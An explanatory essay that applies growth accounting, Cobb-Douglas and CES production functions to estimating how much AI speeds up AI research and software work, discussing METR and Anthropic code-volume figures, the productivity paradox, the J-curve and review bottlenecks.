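Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is hours of labor, and A is productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of capital and labor. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output depends on capital. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output. With α = 0.3, doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23.

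Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the change in that sum over time gives the growth rates:

g(Y) = g(A) + α·g(K) + (1 − α)·g(L)

Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labor, but not of A. Solow therefore found it by subtraction:

g(A) = g(Y) − α·g(K) − (1 − α)·g(L)

He set α equal to the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In a competitive market, firms hire until the last worker adds output worth about as much as the wage. If wages make up 70% of income, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.7%, so 1 − α is 0.7.

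Suppose output grows by 4% a year, capital by 5% and labor by 1%, with α = 0.3. Capital contributes 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points, and labor contributes 0.7 × 1, or 0.7 points. The remaining 1.8 points, 45% of growth, are the Solow residual.

The real residual was even larger. Output per hour in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow attributed only an eighth of the increase to workers having more capital. A year earlier, the economist Moses Abramovitz had found a similarly large remainder and called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance". Nobody observes A. New technology raises it, but so do better schooling, better management, the move of workers from farms to factories, and mistakes in the data. Attributing the remainder to technology, or to AI, is therefore an interpretation.

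### The accounts of AI research

The same subtraction works for AI models, in two stages. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how well the training method uses it. Researchers call the second factor algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. In logarithms the two add up:

growth of capability = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

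This assumes that a doubling of compute and a doubling of efficiency count equally. If a company uses four times as much training compute each year and its efficiency triples, it gains 2 doublings from compute and 1.6 from efficiency, so compute accounts for 56% of the growth. AI that helps with research adds mainly to the efficiency term. Efficiency is a residual in these accounts, since analysts infer it from how much compute models needed to reach a given score.

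The second stage explains the growth of efficiency by research. Research input R combines the number of researchers L, their uplift U and experiment compute C:

R = (U·L)^a · C^(1−a)

Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI systems, uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a is roughly 0.55. With that value, doubling the uplift multiplies research input by 1.46, and doubling experiment compute multiplies it by 1.37. AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double research input by itself. By Kwa's figure, compute triples every year, which raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI.

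Kwa assumes that compute grows 8-fold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Research input would then be 5.1 times as large. On a log scale, compute accounts for 57% of that rise and AI for 43%. Someone who saw only the total rise and attributed it all to AI would overstate AI's contribution by more than a factor of two.

Kwa's uplift refers to speed, and the formula treats 1,000 researchers working at twice their normal speed as equal to 2,000 researchers. The faster 1,000 would probably achieve more, because a larger staff duplicates more of its own work and spends more time on coordination.

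### Why a steady pace needs growing inputs

More research input doesn't raise the pace of progress in proportion, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Charles Jones built this into growth theory in 1995. With E for algorithmic efficiency, a simple version is

growth rate of E = c·R / E^θ

where c is a constant and θ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If θ is zero, a constant research effort produces constant growth. If θ is above zero, every gain in E makes the next one more expensive, and the growth rate stays constant only if R grows along with E^θ. That requires

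g(E) = g(R)/θ

Computer chips fit this pattern. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that chip density had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it had risen 18-fold. The steady pace known as Moore's law thus depended on research effort growing by about 7% a year.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expresses the same relation as r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the formula above, r equals 1/θ. The chip figures give an r of about 5. The software estimates are lower: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training efficiency in image recognition, and 3.5 for problem solvers.

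In this example of uplift under diminishing returns, r is 1 and research input has doubled every year for a long time, so efficiency has also doubled every year. The table gives the factor by which efficiency grows in each of the four years after one thing changes.

| What changes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: input keeps doubling | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
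| Input stops growing | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| AI gives a one-time uplift that doubles input | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.14 | 2.07 |
| Uplift rises by half every year | 2.26 | 2.67 | 2.88 | 2.96 |

The one-time uplift temporarily speeds up efficiency growth and leaves efficiency at nearly twice the level it would have had. Efficiency growth stays faster only if effective input itself grows faster, as in the bottom row, where effective input triples every year and efficiency eventually does too.

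The burst fades faster when inputs were already growing faster. In the table, half of the extra growth rate is gone after about seven months. In a field whose research input grows by 7% a year, as it did for chips, that would take nearly six years. So where inputs grow slowly, a single uplift could look like a permanent increase in the growth rate for most of a decade.

If AI systems did all the research, each gain in efficiency would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research input would grow with efficiency. Progress would then speed up by itself if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for software, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it's unclear which would happen. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%.

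### From lines of code to uplift

The accounts so far require the uplift as an input, but no one observes it directly. In a July 2026 note, Kwa instead started from an observed rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce and asked what uplift would explain it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 through 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when the company's model Claude started running code by itself, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the average engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

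Kwa treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of two products, code and everything else (deciding what to test, reading results, writing, talking to colleagues):

Y = N^β · O^(1−β)

N is the amount of code, O the amount of other work, and β the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, the uplift is

U = M^β

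Kwa sets β to 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.8. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2.

Anthropic's daily code volume per engineer has since risen much further, to more than 45 times the 2024 average in the third quarter of 2026, according to its IPO prospectus, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The table applies the same formula to each quarter.

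| Quarter | Code per person relative to the earlier level | Uplift with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 45 | 6.7 |

The last increase is much larger than the earlier ones. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, code per person grew about 1.8-fold a quarter. At that pace, it would have reached about 14 times the earlier level in the third quarter, a third of the reported figure. Either Anthropic's engineers changed how they work within a few months or the two figures measure slightly different things.

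The result also depends heavily on β, which is a guess about how people spent their time before AI. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the uplift from 1.9 to 4.3 for the 8-fold rise in code, and from 3.1 to 14 for the 45-fold rise. An error in β matters more when the rise in code is larger, because β is an exponent.

Averaging also distorts the estimate. The 8-fold figure is a mean across contributors, and the formula overstates the average uplift whenever their gains are uneven. Suppose half of them write 15 times as much code as before and the other half write the same amount. The mean is still 8, for which the formula gives an uplift of 2.8. Applied to each group separately, it gives uplifts of 3.9 and 1, which average 2.4.

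Researcher uplift is also larger than the speed-up of research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 multiplies research input by 1.8, and an uplift of 6.7 multiplies it by 2.8. Kwa thinks this explains most of the gap between his estimate and that of Anthropic, which said in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two.

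### What the extra lines are worth

All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality.

Models may use more lines than people for the same job. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on programmers' tasks. The ten programmers who had tasks of both kinds added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when using AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold rise by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of 2.1. The evidence is thin, since it covers ten people and models from more than a year before Anthropic's figures. Kwa argues that verbosity can't explain most of the recent rise, because models already wrote the majority of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025 and code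 per person has more than tripled since. That argument is weaker if people now read less of the code, and Kwa concedes that code may grow more verbose when researchers have no time to read it.

People also write code they would not have bothered with before. At METR, Kwa's examples include a tool that draws a map of all the tasks in a project, and rebuilding a project's whole statistical method to check one result. Such code has some value, but less than the time it would have taken by hand, or someone would have written it earlier. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody had assigned a person to do it, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

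Kwa tried to allow for this with a second model, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code far more than high-stakes code. If half of coding time went to each kind before AI, an 8-fold rise in total code could mean that low-stakes code is written 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.5. Varying the split within limits he considers plausible gives 2.3 to 2.7, and also correcting for verbosity lowers that range to 1.8 to 2.1.

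METR's staff disagree about what to conclude. Kwa says the modeling assumptions and the conclusion are his own opinion. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to concluding so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, real code output has risen only about 2.5-fold. The formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also thinks the choice of which employees to count matters more than Kwa allows.

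Their disagreement is about how much the line count is inflated. For the uplift to fall below 2, the true rise in useful code must be less than 4-fold. That requires an inflation factor of 2 in the second quarter, which Rush's assumptions easily produce, and 11 in the third. Applying Rush's threefold discount to the third quarter would still leave a 15-fold rise and an uplift of 3.9, although there is no reason to expect the discount to stay the same as volume grows.

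Anthropic's own assessment implies that the 45-fold rise should be steeply discounted. According to Europa Press, the company wrote in the prospectus that it might soon meet its internal definition of "dramatically accelerated progress" attributable to AI, basing this on expected rather than current models. Kwa takes the threshold to be a doubling of the overall pace, which requires a researcher uplift of 3.5 and therefore about a 12-fold rise in useful code. If Anthropic had not reached that threshold, less than a third of the 45-fold rise was real, though how much the company has accelerated is in dispute.

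In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research employees was that they produced about 4 times what they would have without AI. The code formula gives 2.4 for that quarter. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat below 4, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

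Outside the AI companies, too, the volume of code has grown faster than the number of finished products. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, quotes figures by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, in which programmers created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review. Full software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase. With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in files would predict twice the output, but the rise in releases matches a β of only 0.19. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since a release can contain more than it used to, but the gap shows how much a count taken early in the process can differ from one taken at the end.

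### The ceiling when inputs are complements

In a Cobb-Douglas function, output can rise without limit as one input grows, even if the other stays fixed. This implies that a company with a fixed number of chips could multiply its research output a hundredfold by adding enough AI researchers. That seems unlikely if every idea needs an experiment to test it.

A more general function, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), lets the analyst choose how well one input can replace another:

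Y = [β·L^ρ + (1 − β)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labor, including AI's, and C is experiment compute. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes, so one can replace the other at a constant rate. As ρ approaches 0, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits the use of the other.

With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula is

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

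If labor and compute both start at 1, output is 1. As labor grows with compute fixed, 0.5/L shrinks toward zero but 0.5/C stays at 0.5. Output therefore approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so adding labor alone can never quite double it.

| Labor, with compute fixed at 1 | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, CES with ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.78 |
| 45 | 6.71 | 1.96 |
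| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

The two functions are almost identical for small changes, so records from years when labor and compute grew roughly together provide little evidence about which one is right. The functions diverge when AI has pushed the labor input far outside its historical range. The ceiling is also sensitive to ρ. With equal weights, it is 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 16 at ρ = −0.25. An analyst who can't distinguish between these values of ρ can't tell how close the ceiling is.

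Anthropic has run into limits of this kind. It reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code rose, and that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Does the choice of function change the uplift?

Kwa tested his estimate by replacing Cobb-Douglas with CES for the split between coding and other work. He measures substitutability by the elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so Cobb-Douglas has σ = 1 and the example with ρ = −1 has σ = 0.5. His version differs from the fixed-compute example only in letting researchers move time from coding to other work when coding gets faster. With σ = 0.5, this raises the ceiling from 2 to 4, because a researcher whose coding takes no time can spend twice as many hours on other work.

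If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, the uplift and the rise in code are

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

An observer who knows M and assumes a value for σ can solve these for g and U. The table shows Kwa's results for the 8-fold rise and what his formulas give for the 45-fold rise.

| σ | Coding speed-up (8-fold) | Time spent coding | Uplift | Coding speed-up (45-fold) | Time spent coding | Uplift |
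|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

For an 8-fold rise in code, the choice of function barely changes the estimate. When code and other work are complements, only an enormous speed-up in coding could have produced so much code, and that frees a lot of time for other work. When they are substitutes, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers spend nearly all their time on code. The two effects almost cancel. Kwa shows that, to a first approximation, they cancel exactly when M is e², or about 7.4, so the estimate is stable only because 8 happens to be close to that value. For a 45-fold rise, the estimate runs from 3.7 to 12.2, and the choice of σ matters more than any other assumption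 except β.

The table also shows that asking researchers how they spend their time could narrow the range. If coding now takes up a fifth of their day, σ is about 0.5 for the 8-fold rise and about 0.7 for the 45-fold rise. Kwa used this reasoning to rule out values of σ below 0.5, on the grounds that coding has surely not become more than 23 times as fast per hour and still takes more than 17% of people's time. The 45-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the 23-fold limit. If coding was half the job, the time spent on it can at most double, so coding must be at least 22.5 times as fast per hour, however the inputs combine. The speed-up can be below 23 only if researchers now do almost nothing but code.

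The method assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Kwa acknowledges that they may not, since coding with AI can be fun and companies can encourage it. A large rise in code would then partly reflect habit and policy, and a 45-fold rise could occur even with strong complements, because much of the additional code would serve no purpose.

### What ends up in the residual

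Growth accounting measures the growth of research output, subtracts the contributions of staff and compute, and attributes the rest to AI. This avoids the guesses about how researchers work that are needed to calculate uplift from code, but any error in measuring output growth or the contributions of staff and compute becomes part of AI's estimated share.

In Solow's formula, an error in α changes the residual by the error times the difference between capital growth and labor growth. In the national example, raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the residual by 0.1 × 4 points, from 1.8 to 1.4. Such errors stay moderate for countries because their inputs grow by a few percent a year. An AI company's compute can triple in a year while its staff grows by a fifth, so a small error in the weights can change the residual a great deal.

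Suppose a company knows that its research output rose 2.2-fold in a year in which its staff grew by 20% and its compute tripled. With weights of 0.55 for staff and 0.45 for compute, the two inputs together explain a 1.81-fold rise. The residual is 2.2/1.81, or 1.21. Since uplift has an exponent of 0.55, the implied uplift is 1.21^(1/0.55), or about 1.4. The table shows how this estimate changes when corrections are applied one at a time.

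| Assumption | Implied uplift |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.4 |
| Compute has a weight of 0.6 | 1.15 |
| Compute has a weight of 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Contractors raised the true growth of staff to 40% | 1.2 |
| A third of the compute now runs AI agents and not experiments | 2.0 |

The bottom row shows a problem specific to AI. The computers that run coding agents can also run experiments, so a company that counts all its chips as experiment compute attributes the agents' work to experiment compute. National accounts have no close equivalent, because factory machines rarely switch from day to day between doing workers' jobs and their usual ones.

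Other unmeasured inputs push the estimate up. A company may buy better training data, use methods that rivals have published, or make a lucky discovery. Each raises its efficiency without appearing in its counts of staff or chips, so growth accounting would count the gain as AI uplift. If these gains did not recur the next year, the residual might fall even though the company's researchers used AI more than before.

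Output can be mismeasured as well. The figure of 2.2 in the example must already account for later improvements being harder to find, so an error in θ produces an error in the residual. Staff may also spend months rebuilding their tools and habits around AI. No series of research output records that investment, so the accounts would understate AI's contribution during those months.

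## Why can a real speed-up stay hidden in output figures?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had bought computers in large numbers since the 1970s, yet since 1973 output per hour had grown at only about half its earlier rate. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which persuaded many economists that computers had been useful all along and that the effect had taken time to appear. Likewise, if a field's output does not speed up, AI may have done little for it, or its gains may not show in the figures.

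### The electric motor

In his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David answered Solow with the precedent of electrification. The first power stations opened in New York and London at the start of the 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. The motors' share reached half about two decades later. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to electric motors.

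He attributed the delay to the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put the whole factory on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes usually required a new building, and an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to pull it down.

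The precedent is a poor guide to when a newer technology will produce gains. Forty years passed between the first power stations and the boom, so anyone defending a disappointing technology can cite the electric motor and ask for more time. David also chose a technology known to have succeeded, but technologies that never produced gains started slowly too.

### Four explanations for a flat series

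Economists have offered at least four explanations for the productivity paradox, and all of them have returned in the debate about AI.

| Explanation | Why output looks flat | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | People need years to reorganize their work around the technology | Most people have used it intensively for years and growth has still not risen |
| Mismeasurement | Output rises, but statisticians miss new, better or free products | The missing output would have to be implausibly large |
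| Small sector | The technology works, but only in a small part of the economy | Output is flat in that part too |
| Overrated technology | The gain on each task is small | Experiments find large gains on ordinary work |

Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if the error grows. A statistical office that misses 1% of output every year still gets the growth rate right. In 2017 the economist Chad Syverson tested whether growing mismeasurement could explain the slowdown in US productivity that began around 2004. It would have had to hide about $3 trillion of output a year, far more than any estimate of the value of free internet services. He also found the slowdown in dozens of countries, and its size was unrelated to how heavily they relied on information technology.

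A real speed-up can stay hidden because it happens in a small part of the economy. The economist Charles Hulten published a rule in 1978 that a productivity gain in one sector raises total productivity by roughly the gain times that sector's share of the economy. Computers made up only about 2% of American companies' capital in the early 1990s, so they could not have added much to growth even if every one of them had been a good investment. Daron Acemoglu applied the rule to AI. He estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth 4.6% of output and cut their cost by about 14.4%, which multiply to a total gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with chatbots and other early tools, so present-day agents would give a larger figure. But the rule also means that research at AI companies, a tiny part of the economy, could double its pace without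 visibly affecting national statistics.

The economist Robert Gordon has long argued that computers were overrated and changed daily life and work less than electricity, running water and the combustion engine did. The boom of the 1990s ended after about a decade, which fits his view better than David's.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson turned the lag explanation into a formula in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a new technology uses staff time to redesign work, train people and write new procedures. This work creates something of lasting value, but the company's accounts record only the wages. Measured productivity falls because the same number of hours produces fewer goods. Later, the new procedures raise output. Since nobody recorded them as capital, statisticians credit the whole gain to productivity. Measured productivity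 therefore dips below its true path and then climbs above it, in a rough J shape.

In growth rates, the relation is approximately

measured growth = true growth − ΔI/Y + u·g(U)

Here Y is measured output, I is the value of one year's unmeasured investment, and ΔI is its change from the year before. U is the stock of unmeasured capital that past investment has built up, g(U) is its growth rate, and u is the share of income it earns. True growth is productivity growth after counting both the unmeasured investment and the unmeasured capital.

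Suppose a company has 100 employees who each make one unit of goods a year. Each year that an employee spends on reorganization lets everyone who makes goods make 0.005 more units a year from the following year on. Nothing else changes, so true growth is zero throughout. The table values reorganization at the goods that the employees doing it would otherwise have made.

| Year | Employees reorganizing | Goods produced | Measured growth | Due to the change in investment | Due to earlier investment |
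|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100.0 | | | |
| 1 | 4 | 96.0 | −4.0% | −4.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 93.8 | −2.2% | −4.3 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 97.5 | +3.9% | −0.3 | +4.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 105.6 | +8.3% | +4.2 | +4.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 112.0 | +6.1% | +4.2 | +1.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 112.0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

An observer in year 2 would conclude that the technology had made the company less productive. In year 4 the same observer would report a boom, although half of that year's growth came from employees returning to their usual jobs.

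The formula also limits how much a lag can hide. Measured growth falls only while unmeasured investment is rising, which is why year 3 already looks better than year 2 even though eight people are still reorganizing. Hiding one percentage point of growth every year would require unmeasured investment to rise by 1% of output every year, or about $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy. After three years, companies would be spending about $900 billion a year on reorganization that does not appear in any statistic. Surveys of how employees spend their time could detect work on that scale.

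Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated past investment of this kind from share prices, because investors value companies that own a lot of computers and software at more than what those assets cost. Their correction raises the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. It assumes that the extra market value reflects hidden capital, but part of that value could reflect market power, since large companies with strong market positions also tend to own a lot of software.

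### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

Output per hour in the US economy outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An annual rate shows how much output per hour would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output per hour rose about 1.2% within the quarter and 2.4% over four quarters. It grew 2.2% in 2025 as a whole, according to *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a summary of the bureau's figures in the trade paper Used Car News.

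Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is well above the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019 but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947, so whether it counts as an acceleration depends on the baseline.

The quarterly figures are also unstable. The bureau first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6%, and growth in the second quarter at only 1.4%, as Newsroom America reported. It has since revised the third-quarter figure to 4.9%. For the third quarter of 2025 it first published 4.9%, then raised that to 5.2% after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised hours worked downward. The 2025 estimate must have fallen since, because the bureau now calls the 4.9% for 2026 the highest rate since 2020. Revising 3.6% to 4.9% changed output per hour in the quarter by about 0.3%. If an industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy tripled its output, the total would rise by 0.2%,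 which is less than that revision.

Most economists who have looked at the recent productivity growth do not think AI explains much of it. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dates the pickup to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. ChatGPT had been available for only a few weeks when the pickup began, so AI is unlikely to have started it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, though they expect large effects later. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

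The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that executives on earnings calls increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements, even though the effect is not clear in the national data. These mentions are weak evidence of a real speed-up because executives are speaking to investors, who reward companies for using AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the 2025 jump in productivity to heavy business investment in AI. But spending on AI is not the same as gaining productivity from it, and a data center can take years to pay off.

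### Bottlenecks

A speed-up can also stay hidden without any delay, because a later step in the work limits output. Suppose a team of programmers submits 20 changes a week and its reviewers can check 25. AI then raises submissions to 60. Merged changes rise to 25 and stay there, while the queue grows by 35 a week. If the team later automates its reviews, merged changes jump to 60 or more within weeks. An observer who follows only merged changes would date the speed-up to the introduction of the review tool and miss that programmers had tripled their pace much earlier.

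Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this effect across the stages of software production. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and used public traces and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each began using an AI tool. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how both groups' output changed over the following 30 weeks. Controls from a year earlier were less likely to be using AI privately than controls from the same year.

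The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types. The agents in the third column edit files while the programmer watches, and the last column also includes agents that work alone.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
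| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The combined figures match those from the *Financial Times* that DeLong quotes, and they add together effects from different groups of developers. The 180% for commits, for example, is the sum of 36%, 109% and another 34% from agents that work alone, so no one observed an average gain of 180% in a single group.

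People may adopt a tool just when they are about to do a lot of work, which would inflate all these gains. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software and may itself save time, came with a 23% rise, far below the 109% for supervised agents. The estimate for releases is the weakest in the table because it covers only the minority of developers who had published releases before adopting a tool. That estimate was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for the agents from GitHub and OpenAI.

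They explain the pattern with a CES function at every stage, which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Fitted to the autocomplete data, the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, so the two are strong complements. If the output of one stage grows by a factor G and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by

G′ = [0.75·G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives gains of 54% for files, 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These are close to the observed gains, which is expected because the model has two parameters chosen to fit five numbers.

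The formula implies that even if AI could write unlimited code instantly, files would rise by at most 59% and releases by at most about 9%. By this estimate, autocomplete had already delivered almost all the extra releases that faster code writing could bring. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, more than the 9% ceiling, so they presumably help with later stages too. The model assumes that developers do not shift time from writing code to reviewing and releasing it. If they do, the ceiling is higher.

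Verbose AI code would exaggerate the gap in gains between the first stage and the last. Demirer and colleagues respond that verbosity does not inflate counts of commits, pull requests or releases, and the gains also shrink between those stages.

Use of new software has changed even less. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not find them. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were excellent. Downloads are therefore a weak test of whether programmers work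 faster.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US developers publish. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the resulting gain in output was only 3.6% by the end of 2024, and experienced programmers accounted for all of it. Coding agents were not yet widespread at that point.

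### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

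The company's output barely changed when the technology chief announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then grew with continued use. Because developers started in different months, these jumps blended into a gradual rise in the company's total. An analyst looking for a change point in that total would find either no clear date or a misleading one.

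He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with those who did not in the same months, and attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI use. The rest of the increase reached everyone at the same time in early 2026. Better models and automated code review could explain it, but so could changes unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect on the company's output somewhere between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more.

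The doubling seems to reflect more work rather than the same work split into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI was costly, however. Claude Code spending per developer rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

Review became the bottleneck because the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company largely got around this by automating reviews, and AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not drop suddenly, but the study has no data on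 outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. If outages or maintenance problems appear later, the count of merged changes will have overstated the gain in 2026.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a similar pattern at 224 organizations that develop AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI. For the most automated contributors ("fleet operators" in the paper), the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

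None of these pull-request studies measured finished products. A company can double its pull requests while its customers see only slightly more new features, so the result from He and colleagues is consistent with the small rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found.

### Counting scientific papers

Researchers have adopted AI quickly. If it made research much faster, one might expect a surge in papers. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for such a surge on arXiv, a website where many scientists post papers before publication. He analyzed the records of nearly all arXiv papers from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000.

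The number of papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category more than quadrupled in recent years, but this is weak evidence that individual researchers work faster, because many have moved into the field. Elsewhere, Brand found at most a slight and recent acceleration. He compared reading the charts to a Rorschach test, and he judged them by eye without testing for a break in the trend. Bekkerman and colleagues found faster growth after 2022 in computer science and physics, so the evidence on totals is mixed.

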